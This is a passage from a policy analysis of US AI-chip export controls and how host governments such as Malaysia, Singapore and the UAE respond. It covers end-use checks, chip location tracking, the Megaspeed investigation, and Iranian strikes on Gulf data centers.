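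Governments can sometimes influence companies without a statute. MIDA handles investment approvals, so an operator that ignored its notice might worry about its next project even if no court could fine it. This pressure is quick and flexible, but it gives the operator no clear rule to follow or decision to appeal. If Malaysia ratified the trade agreement, it would probably have to replace some of this informal pressure with law.

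Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, describes the system as Malaysian, citing the permit requirement and the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's general export control law, as controls that Malaysia already had. Yin likewise notes that Malaysia was cooperating with the United States under the act before the agreement. These facts support the claim that export control is not a foreign idea in Malaysia. But the permit requirement singles out chips of US origin, and the disclosure plan covers only chips under US controls. A purely Malaysian policy on dangerous technology would have little reason to depend on where a chip came from.

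Johari told operators on December 1 to proceed with their projects because the restrictions affect only the most advanced American chips. This is true of the license requirement, but the blacklist notice applies to all hosting and services, whatever chips the customer uses.

### Singapore asks for trusted access

Singapore responded within hours of the announcement on November 16. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and talking to American authorities about "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

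The request concerns the advantage the rule gives American companies, which do not need the new license. A Singaporean telephone company that wants its own Nvidia servers may have to wait for chips that Microsoft or Amazon can install immediately in the same city.

The effect on the rest of Singapore's economy is smaller. A local bank can still rent computing power from an American cloud company. Hendrichs thinks the rule hits operators with Chinese-owned customers hardest. In Singapore, he also includes traders that buy servers there and ship them elsewhere, and organizations that want to own their chips, such as telephone companies, research institutes and "sovereign AI" projects. He told CNA that the rule mainly hurts the region's hopes of hosting the computers itself.

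Under the UAE's July arrangement, a possible model for trusted access, Emirati government agencies and G42 can receive advanced chips without a license. Singapore's agencies have no such exemption. Singapore might seek a similar list of exempt recipients, which would let Washington approve particular companies without easing the rule for the traders it worries about. However, G42 had to accept a deadline for becoming a US company, and a Singaporean company might not want the same terms.

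Singapore also defended its reputation. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government said it does not condone companies that use their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said that companies that break Singapore's laws can be certain the government will investigate them, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, but she did not promise to punish breaches of American export law. Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed fits this approach because it concerns suspected false declarations about servers, an offense under Singapore's own law.

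The Singaporean statements include nothing like Johari's warning that operators should follow American rules or leave. Singapore can perhaps be more careful because it has about 6,000 American companies, by Teo's count, and an established export control system, and because its appeal to investors depends less on data centers than Johor's does.

Singapore and Malaysia have both complained that they lack information from the American side. Teo said that Singapore had asked for American help in checking Megaspeed's declarations, and that the American server maker Supermicro had given Singapore's investigators very little information. Malaysia wants a list of chip buyers. The US government has named both countries as diversion risks, so it has an interest in helping them investigate. But as Teo acknowledged, American agencies may have good reasons to withhold evidence if they are preparing their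 own cases.

By November 18, Teo had spoken with Under Secretary Kessler of the US Commerce Department, and the two governments had agreed to keep discussing arrangements for continued access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The agreement did not exempt any Singaporean company from the license requirement.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government was "prepared" for the rule. She said Thailand did not want to be a transshipment hub for American goods going to China and would examine companies, "especially data centers", more closely.

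Thailand has fewer legal powers to control sensitive exports than Malaysia or Singapore. It has a framework for doing so but has not fully implemented it, according to an analysis in CNA by Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Unless it does, Thai officials may find suspicious shipments that they have no clear power to stop.

Indonesia said only that it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects on operations and investment. Wihardja notes that the country has no dedicated export control system and relies on scattered customs, trade and sector laws. A company might therefore import chips legally and send them to another country without clear legal consequences.

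Indonesia has still taken one of the most forceful actions of any government in the region. Earlier in 2026, Ang reports, Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry that the FBI had requested. A host without a modern export control law can therefore help US investigators when it wants to, but a single raid does not replace routine controls on every shipment.

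The reason for including Brazil in the rule is less obvious than the reason for including the four Southeast Asian countries. Hendrichs observes that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia.

Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, has called on Southeast Asian countries to coordinate and to use the digital economy agreement of their regional bloc, ASEAN, to make the case for their data centers. Brazil would be outside any such regional response. A joint position could stop the US from playing the Southeast Asian governments against one another, but they want different things. Singapore is seeking access for its own companies, while Malaysia also has to protect a large industry with Chinese customers. Each might prefer a separate deal like the UAE's if it could get one.

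### The Southeast Asian responses compared

The table shows each government's position as of December 1, 2026.

| Government | What it said | What it changed in its own law | What it asked of Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Operators must follow US rules or should not operate in the country | Permit for moving US-origin AI chips since July 2025; disclosure law planned | Clarification of the rule, a list of chip importers, and total tariffs of no more than 19 percent |
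| Singapore | It does not condone companies that use a Singapore connection to break other countries' laws | No change reported; it already had export control laws | Trusted access for Singaporean companies, and help with the Megaspeed investigation |
| Thailand | It is prepared for the rule and will examine data centers more closely | No change reported; its export control framework is incomplete | No request reported |
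| Indonesia | It is reviewing the rule and consulting industry | No change reported; it has no dedicated export control law | No request reported |

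## Can anyone tell whether the conditions are being kept?

Officials can find out where a chip is by visiting the building. Learning who is using it over a network is much harder, and learning what work it is doing is harder still. The November 2026 rule depends mostly on who uses the chips, which a visit may not reveal.

### What each party can observe

| Question | US government | Host government | Operator |
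|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips at the site? | Chip makers' sales records; visits, if the host consents | Customs records; visits under its own law | Its own servers; a landlord sees a tenant's servers only from outside |
| Who is using them? | Customer checks that suppliers collect; records that companies hand over | What local law makes operators disclose | Its direct customers, but not always their owners or clients |
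| What are they being used for? | Little without the operator's logs | Little without the operator's logs | Power use and network traffic; more if it manages the software |

Malaysia does not require data centers to name their end users or companies to get a permit to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, but the government has no register to check this estimate against.

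Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some customer information and tells them to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services. That cap is just below the share at which BIS says its 2023 control applies. A partner with a large site could stay within Nvidia's cap and still exceed the November threshold many times over.

Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, told CNA that it is hard to establish who controls data centers' operations because their owners range from pension funds to cloud providers.

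### How an end-use check works

BIS carries out most end-use checks after a shipment, and some beforehand to find out whether the buyer is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the process. An analyst in the United States uses trade records, license files and intelligence reports to pick a shipment. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an official abroad arranges the check through the US embassy. The official then visits the site, looks for the goods and collects evidence.

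The visit ends in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the holder is using the item as US rules require, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach. "Unverified" means the official could not complete the check, perhaps because the company did not cooperate or nobody could find the item. BIS puts companies rated unfavorable or unverified on an internal watch list. It also considers those rated unverified for its public Unverified List, which warns exporters about them.

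The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, did about 88 percent of them. BIS had 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each did roughly 135 checks a year. In July 2026 Under Secretary Kessler (2026), who heads BIS, told Congress that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for money to raise the number to 65. His figure may include staff that the 2025 count left out.

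These officers check goods of every kind, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. BIS selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check in fiscal year 2024, or one in ten thousand, according to a second audit from June, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). AI chips are easier to check than that ratio suggests, because large numbers of them sit in relatively few buildings. Malaysia had 55 operating data centers in November 2026. One visit a year to each would equal about 3 percent of the checks BIS already does worldwide, though counting thousands of servers takes longer than finding one machine tool.

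The follow-up has been weak. Of the 642 checks that BIS selected for China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, the June audit found 99 still open in its records. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The May audit found that analysts searched millions of shipping records by hand, with each analyst using a different method. BIS agreed to both recommendations in the June audit and to four of the six in the May audit. A law passed in 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress that cover end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

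### When a check fails

An end-use check is an exercise of American authority abroad, so it needs the host government's consent. That government can refuse openly or delay until the visit is no longer useful.

Under a timetable adopted in October 2022, BIS can put a company on the Unverified List if a government prevents a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. In December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because it could not complete checks in Russia. The same month it took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after Beijing allowed checks. The penalty falls on the company even when the government caused the delay, which gives companies a reason to press their government to cooperate.

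Companies can also obstruct checks. In July 2024, BIS blacklisted two firms in the UAE for repeated delay or evasion during checks, including giving false or incomplete information, according to its rule in the Federal Register.

No host government in Southeast Asia has publicly refused a check on AI chips, and Singapore's police took part in one in June 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24, 2026, that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but was working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He did not describe the mechanism. If it gave American officials a standing right to visit, it would go well beyond case-by-case consent.

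### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply rules out mainland China, but it would not distinguish a data center in Johor from one in Singapore or on the nearest Indonesian islands.

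The check works only when the chip is switched on and connected. It doesn't show who is using the chip, so a server in Johor would pass even if a company in Shanghai were renting it.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and House members introduced a companion bill. As introduced, the act would require that advanced chips have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the act becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

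Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no hidden access and no remote off switch, because hackers could use these features too. Its objection is strongest against controls built permanently into the hardware. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. This avoids a hidden control, but a company moving chips illegally would have little reason to install it.

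China objected to chip tracking before any law required it. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A host government could worry similarly about its own ministries' servers, though a rough location reveals much less than the real-time record of workloads that G42 is testing in the UAE.

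### What power use can reveal

Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chips and their electricity use. The technology news site Tom's Hardware argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many AI chips a site has from its power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Computers drawing 14 megawatts could contain very different numbers of AI chips. TrendForce estimates that a 72-chip GB300 server draws 140 kilowatts, so the computers could be 100 of these servers, with 7,200 chips. They could also be servers with about 11,000 of the older H100s, since an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. There could be many more chips if the machines were half idle, or almost none if most of the machines were ordinary servers.

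Power data can still limit how many chips a site could be running. A site that never draws more than 14 megawatts cannot be running 20,000 GB300 chips at full load. If an operator declares 7,200 of these chips and the building draws only 2 megawatts month after month, most of them are idle, switched off or somewhere else, and an inspector has a good reason to visit. Unused reserved capacity is weak evidence of a violation by itself, because operators may reserve power long before they need it. Johari, the Malaysian trade minister, said a data center that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 will have to pay for the rest.

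Measuring power use works least well for the November rule. Four GB300 servers exceed the threshold for Chinese customers, but together they draw about 560 kilowatts, less than 0.3 percent of a 200-megawatt site's power. Daily variation in the cooling system's power use would hide a breach of that size.

### The Megaspeed and Speedmatrix case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was founded in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centers and installs its own servers there. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and described the company as Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips.

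One allegation is that some of the hardware went on to China, and the other is that chips stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese companies. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian company YTL. An inspector who counted every server in Johor could disprove the first allegation for that site but would not learn whether the chips there served Chinese companies. Serving them might not have been illegal at the time, unless BIS is right about what its 2023 control already covered.

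#### What the three governments did

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, seventeen months after the inspection.

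Singapore's home affairs ministry said that companies under investigation over server declarations had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that police were checking whether the servers then went elsewhere, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over suspected false declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

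Malaysian ministers gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. Johari said on November 10 that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix. Days later, the home minister said police had been investigating alleged chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, with Johari's ministry in the lead, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Both statements can be true if the older investigation did not target Speedmatrix, but the home minister would not say whether it did. By November 13, the trade ministry was checking with customs whether chips that Speedmatrix brought in had left the country.

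Malaysian law may not cover the period that matters most. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records The New York Times cited. Malaysia did not require permits for chips leaving the country until July 2025. For shipments that left before then, prosecutors would probably need to prove another offense, such as a false customs declaration.

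Each government held a different part of the evidence. The United States had Nvidia's sales records, Singapore had the declarations made as servers passed through, and Malaysia could inspect the sites and its own export records. The governments did not share all of this evidence. Wong said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". Anwar, the Malaysian prime minister, said on November 13 that neither country had sent Malaysia a formal request.

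#### What the company says and what remains unproved

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. In December 2025 it said inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, 2026). The Malaysian ministry replied in November 2026 that its visits were routine and that it had never cleared the company (The Business Times, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). BIS has not published what its agents found. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Megaspeed is paying for the count, but the count could be useful evidence if the firm published its method and gave investigators access.

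By late November the United States had announced no charges against Megaspeed. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the joint statement did not identify the chips at issue or the rules the company may have broken. An Entity List decision requires much less proof than a conviction, and BIS cited a risk of diversion.

Even the ownership of one listed company, MSFusion, is disputed. Stock exchange filings by a Malaysian land developer describe it as a Megaspeed subsidiary, but MSFusion denies any "equity relationship". AFP found corporate records that name a Cayman Islands holding company as MSFusion's owner and show that MSFusion and Megaspeed share a director, according to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties*. BIS now expects data centers to find out who ultimately controls each customer, but MSFusion's ownership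 is still disputed after governments and reporters have examined the case for more than a year.

### Training a Chinese model in Thailand

The use of the chips is the hardest thing to check from outside, but Washington claims to know it in at least one case. Ryan Fedasiuk, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times in November 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand, "as the White House stated earlier this fall". He did not explain what evidence the White House had, and his account includes no response from Moonshot or Thailand to the specific claim. He says China generally denies that any smuggling takes place or that its laboratories depend on foreign computing power.

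If the claim is true, American agencies can sometimes learn which machines trained a model, perhaps from suppliers' records or intelligence. It doesn't show that they can do so routinely or during training. It also doesn't establish a breach, because Thailand was not on the 2023 license list and the legal status of renting was unsettled.

After the June 2025 reports of a Chinese company training a language model in Malaysia, the country's trade ministry checked whether anyone had broken local law and said that data centers could make their own commercial decisions within that law, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025). Malaysia had no rule of its own about what a data center's customers could train.

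### What oversight has caught

In the largest case so far, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. None of the three has been convicted. The United States has charged 17 people over semiconductor smuggling in six investigations, including this one.

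Host governments have caught some shipments themselves. In February 2025 Singapore charged three people who had allegedly declared Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have gone elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. Malaysian customs intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026. Customs officers could check these shipments against their paperwork, but they have no shipment to inspect when a customer rents the same chips over a network.

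## How do host governments weigh the investment against the oversight?

Host governments have mostly accepted American oversight in exchange for American chips. Officials speak readily about the investment and much less about the drawbacks of the conditions, so outsiders have to infer part of their reasoning from what they do. Malaysia worries most about the Chinese business it may lose. In the Gulf, the largest new harm in 2026 came from Iranian drones and missiles, which hit American-run data centers in Bahrain and the UAE.

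### What the hosts gain

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion) of data center and cloud projects, or 35.2 percent of all approved investment, The Straits Times reported. Across all sectors, American investors accounted for about RM60 billion, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for about RM38 billion each. This mix gives Malaysia's government good reason to avoid offending either the United States or China.

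Approvals include money that companies may spend years later or not at all. The United Nations' trade agency counted only US$4 billion of data center investment in Malaysia in the first three quarters of 2025, and US$9 billion in Thailand, according to CNA. The Malaysian and UN figures cover different years and probably define investment differently, but the gap is a reason to treat the larger totals as planned spending.

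Much of the money also leaves the country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data center. In Malaysia, which imports its AI chips, roughly 80 of every 100 ringgit spent on a new site therefore go to equipment that comes largely from abroad, and 20 to the building, the power and cooling systems, and labor. A finished site employs technicians and guards, but far fewer people than a factory that cost the same.

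A host government's tax revenue from a data center depends on the tax breaks it granted to win the project. According to the Carnegie study, typical US state tax breaks are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt site over its life, or about 3 percent of the site's value, while a one-year delay costs the owner an estimated $550 million. A host that can provide permits and electricity quickly may therefore not need to offer a tax holiday as well.

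Local computing power matters most to governments that want sensitive work to stay under their own law. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). A Gulf site can also serve neighboring regions faster than an American one. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, puts the round trip for data between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. That difference matters in a live voice conversation, but a person waiting ten seconds for a long written answer would hardly notice it.

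Just Security describes speculation that the Gulf states committed to American AI technology partly to secure US military support even after their oil runs out. Emirati and Saudi officials have not presented the deals that way, so this motive remains an inference.

### What Malaysia stands to lose

Malaysian operators with large Chinese customers now need American licenses. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, told CNA that he expected delays of months for new projects by companies with Chinese links. Lenders will not commit until they know when the chips will arrive, and some Malaysian deals were already on hold before BIS issued the November rule.

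Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told The Straits Times that investors had become more selective but had not left. An unnamed Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's estimate, but his explanation is plausible. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price and had set aside half of it for Chinese clients. Some were prepared to pay a penalty for unused power because they expected the profit to exceed it.

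The loss to the national economy looks small, though most of it would fall on Johor. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the American restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times. That case assumes that data centers suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. By comparison, the economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The small estimated loss may help explain why ministers in Kuala Lumpur promised so quickly to comply, but none of them has given it as a reason.

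Hosts also face problems unrelated to American conditions. The Straits Times has reported complaints about pylons, noise and property in Johor. Cooling is also harder in the tropics and the desert. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a hot climate lowers the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt site by $60 million compared with a cool one like Finland's. That figure covers only the owner's extra electricity bill, not the water a town gives up or the strain on the public grid.

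### The attacks on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. A nearby explosion damaged a third data center, in Bahrain. AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Water from fire suppression systems caused further damage. Several large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions.

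AWS at first said recovery would take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and AWS's whole region there became unavailable. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Bahrain again, and satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites. In mid-September AWS told customers it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere in time. AWS said it had exhausted every option for recovering what the remaining customers had left there.

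Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site in March because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that less sensitive contractor data may have been affected. Joseph Farsakh goes further in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, claiming that the AWS systems serving Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for American forces, which Gorman's account does not support. If Farsakh is right, Gulf governments were taking a military risk for a customer whose work they could not see.

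Iran published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. In April it released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed.

Farsakh describes advisers in Gulf governments asking whether their ties to Washington made them safer or made them targets. He notes that the UAE, which had moved closest to the United States and Israel, suffered more than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. But he also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14 percent each, compared with about 5 percent for the UAE. Keeping more distance from Washington may have spared Kuwait and Qatar some missiles, but they still depended on the Strait of Hormuz to export their oil and gas.

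### What the war did to the economics

Before the war, the UAE's main attraction for American companies was speed. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States. It found similar total costs but cheaper energy in the United States, contrary to the common claim that Gulf electricity is the bargain. Gulf industrial power cost around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour before the war, according to The Next Web. That was far below the 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe, but above the 7.5 cents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States.

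The Carnegie study finds that the UAE's advantage is a shorter wait for a grid connection, which GovAI did not model. It estimates 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Its financial model then compares the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt site in both countries, with and without a war.

| Scenario | Added delay | Rise in building costs, excluding computers | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value of the UAE site compared with the US site |
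|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

The American site is worth about $10 billion over its life, so even the short war costs the Emirati site roughly $500 million. The long war costs the Emirati site more than $1.1 billion and moves the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries in the model.

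These estimates may be too favorable to the UAE. After fighting began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf reportedly rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. That rate is five to ten times those in the model, although an owner might insure only part of a site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their war scenarios highly uncertain. However, customers matter more than location in the model. A 5 percent rise in revenue would add about 8.5 percent to a site's value, enough to offset the loss from the short war but not the long one.

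Protecting the buildings costs less than delaying them. Jane Mason, whose company sells blast-proof panels, estimated that features such as perimeter walls would add 5 to 7 percent to costs, according to Fattah and colleagues. People briefed on the Emirati plans told Reuters that officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

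Soliman argues that Iran's attacks did not change the case for building data centers in the Gulf. He cites figures to early May showing that 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones produced 403 impacts, so defenses stopped about 95 percent of them. That rate protects a country well but is less reassuring to a data center's owner, since damage to three buildings crippled Amazon's service in two countries. His argument about money is stronger. Gulf states often provide the capital for these projects, which reduces the American partners' risk but leaves the host governments with more of the loss if a site is destroyed.

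### Does a host gain power once the site exists?

Companies worry about what a foreign government will do after they have built something they cannot move. Raymond Vernon, an American economist who studied multinational companies, called this problem the obsolescing bargain in 1971. A mining company can demand generous terms before it digs, because the host needs its money and the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is producing, the company cannot get its money back by leaving, so the host can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or take over the mine.

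An AI data center is only partly like a mine. The land, building and grid connection stay where they are, so a host could press their owner for better terms, as Vernon described. But chips and servers make up most of the investment, and owners replace them every three to six years. A government that seized a site would have working computers that steadily became less competitive. According to an estimate in the Carnegie study, annual depreciation on computing equipment is about seven times the cost of electricity. The foreign supplier therefore controls a much more expensive input than the host does.

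The record so far fits Vernon's theory poorly. Malaysia had dozens of operating data centers in November 2026, yet its terms became stricter. The UAE won much better terms in July, before its flagship campus had any chips running, and BIS cited the war, Emirati investment in America and export controls as its reasons. Hussain (2026) argued in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* that Washington could renew its leverage each year by tying that year's shipments to the UAE's compliance. Six months later, BIS gave up much of that leverage by letting G42 buy without a license, though it kept the April 2027 deadline.

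The theory may apply better to Emirati investment in the United States. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX planned to put about $7 billion into the Stargate data centers there. Once the data centers are built, that money is sunk and subject to American law.

A host can still gain some power as its site ages. Older chips remain useful for running finished models, so a government that only wants those services can do without a generation of new hardware, though one that wants to train the most advanced models cannot.

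### Control over a chokepoint

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a different account of this kind of power, which they called weaponized interdependence. Global networks of money, data and trade tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

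Nvidia's chips are a hub of this kind, and BIS has the legal powers to use it. Blacklisting Megaspeed was a chokepoint measure, which cuts off access to the hub. Requiring suppliers to collect customer checks from foreign data centers is an attempt at a panopticon, which uses the hub to gather information.

Farrell and Newman's theory explains November 2026 better than Vernon's does, but cutting off chips works more slowly than cutting off payment messages. A bank that loses SWIFT loses it the same day, whereas a data center that loses Nvidia keeps the chips it has, so the denial takes effect over years as the hardware ages. Monitoring chip use from the hub is also difficult, because Nvidia's sales records do not show who later rents a server. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear a chokepoint to look for ways around it, and hosts have begun to do so.

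### An invented example of the choice

Suppose a host can choose between two kinds of chips for the next five years. Licensed American chips earn 100 a year, but each year, including the first, there is some chance that Washington cuts the host off and the income stops for good. Alternative chips earn a guaranteed 60 a year, or 300 in all. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores that money earned sooner is worth more.

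If the chance of a cut-off is 10 percent a year, the host has a 90 percent chance of earning 100 in the first year, an 81 percent chance in the second, and so on. Its expected income over five years is 90 + 81 + 73 + 66 + 59, or about 369, which makes the American chips the better choice. At 20 percent the total falls to 269, and the alternative is better. The two options have the same expected income when the chance of a cut-off is about 17 percent a year.

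Oversight also has costs, such as security staff, compliance lawyers and lost customers. If these come out of the 100 each year, the host can accept less risk.

| Yearly cost of oversight | Highest yearly chance of a cut-off at which the licensed chips still win |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 17% |
| 10 | About 13% |
| 20 | About 9% |
| 30 | About 5% |
| 40 | None; the two options are equal even without any risk |

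A host may still benefit from paying for oversight if that makes a cut-off less likely. For example, if an uncooperative host faces a 20 percent yearly risk of a cut-off, it might expect 269. If cooperating costs 10 a year but halves the risk, the host can expect about 332, which is also more than the alternative's 300. Malaysia's quick promise to comply would make sense on this reasoning, though its ministers have not described it that way.

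The example also assumes that a host has no alternative if it loses its American chips. Suppose instead that it loses one year's income and then switches to an alternative that earns 60 a year. Each year it stays with the licensed chips, it earns 40 more than it would with the alternative if they keep running, and 60 less if they stop. If oversight has no cost, the licensed chips are the better choice unless the yearly risk of losing them exceeds 40 percent. A second supplier therefore makes it safer to depend on the first. A host that keeps in touch with Huawei may be preparing to leave the American system or making it safer to stay.

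### How hosts hedge

Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral and take data center investment from both the United States and China, according to the ISEAS researcher Maria Monica Wihardja. She told CNA that hosting both American and Chinese technology makes the host countries look like "friends to their own friends' enemies". Malaysia found in 2025 that it had little room to stay neutral, and distanced itself from the Huawei project within two days.

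Malaysia's other, slower hedge is to develop its own chip designs. In March 2025 it signed a ten-year, US$250 million deal with the British chip designer ARM, which will license seven of its designs to the country and train 10,000 engineers, according to Fulcrum's *Saving Malaysia’s AI Dream Amid Shifting US Tech and Trade Policies*. In the article, economist Tham Siew Yean recommends that Malaysia find more chip suppliers and court both American and Chinese investors. Any resulting Malaysian designs are unlikely to replace Nvidia's best products within the life of the present data centers.

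"We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it," the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said of American technology in May 2026, according to Soliman. But the Emirati investor MGX also increased its commitment to a data center in Paris built around the French AI company Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. Just Security infers that both investors wanted options outside the American and Chinese systems.

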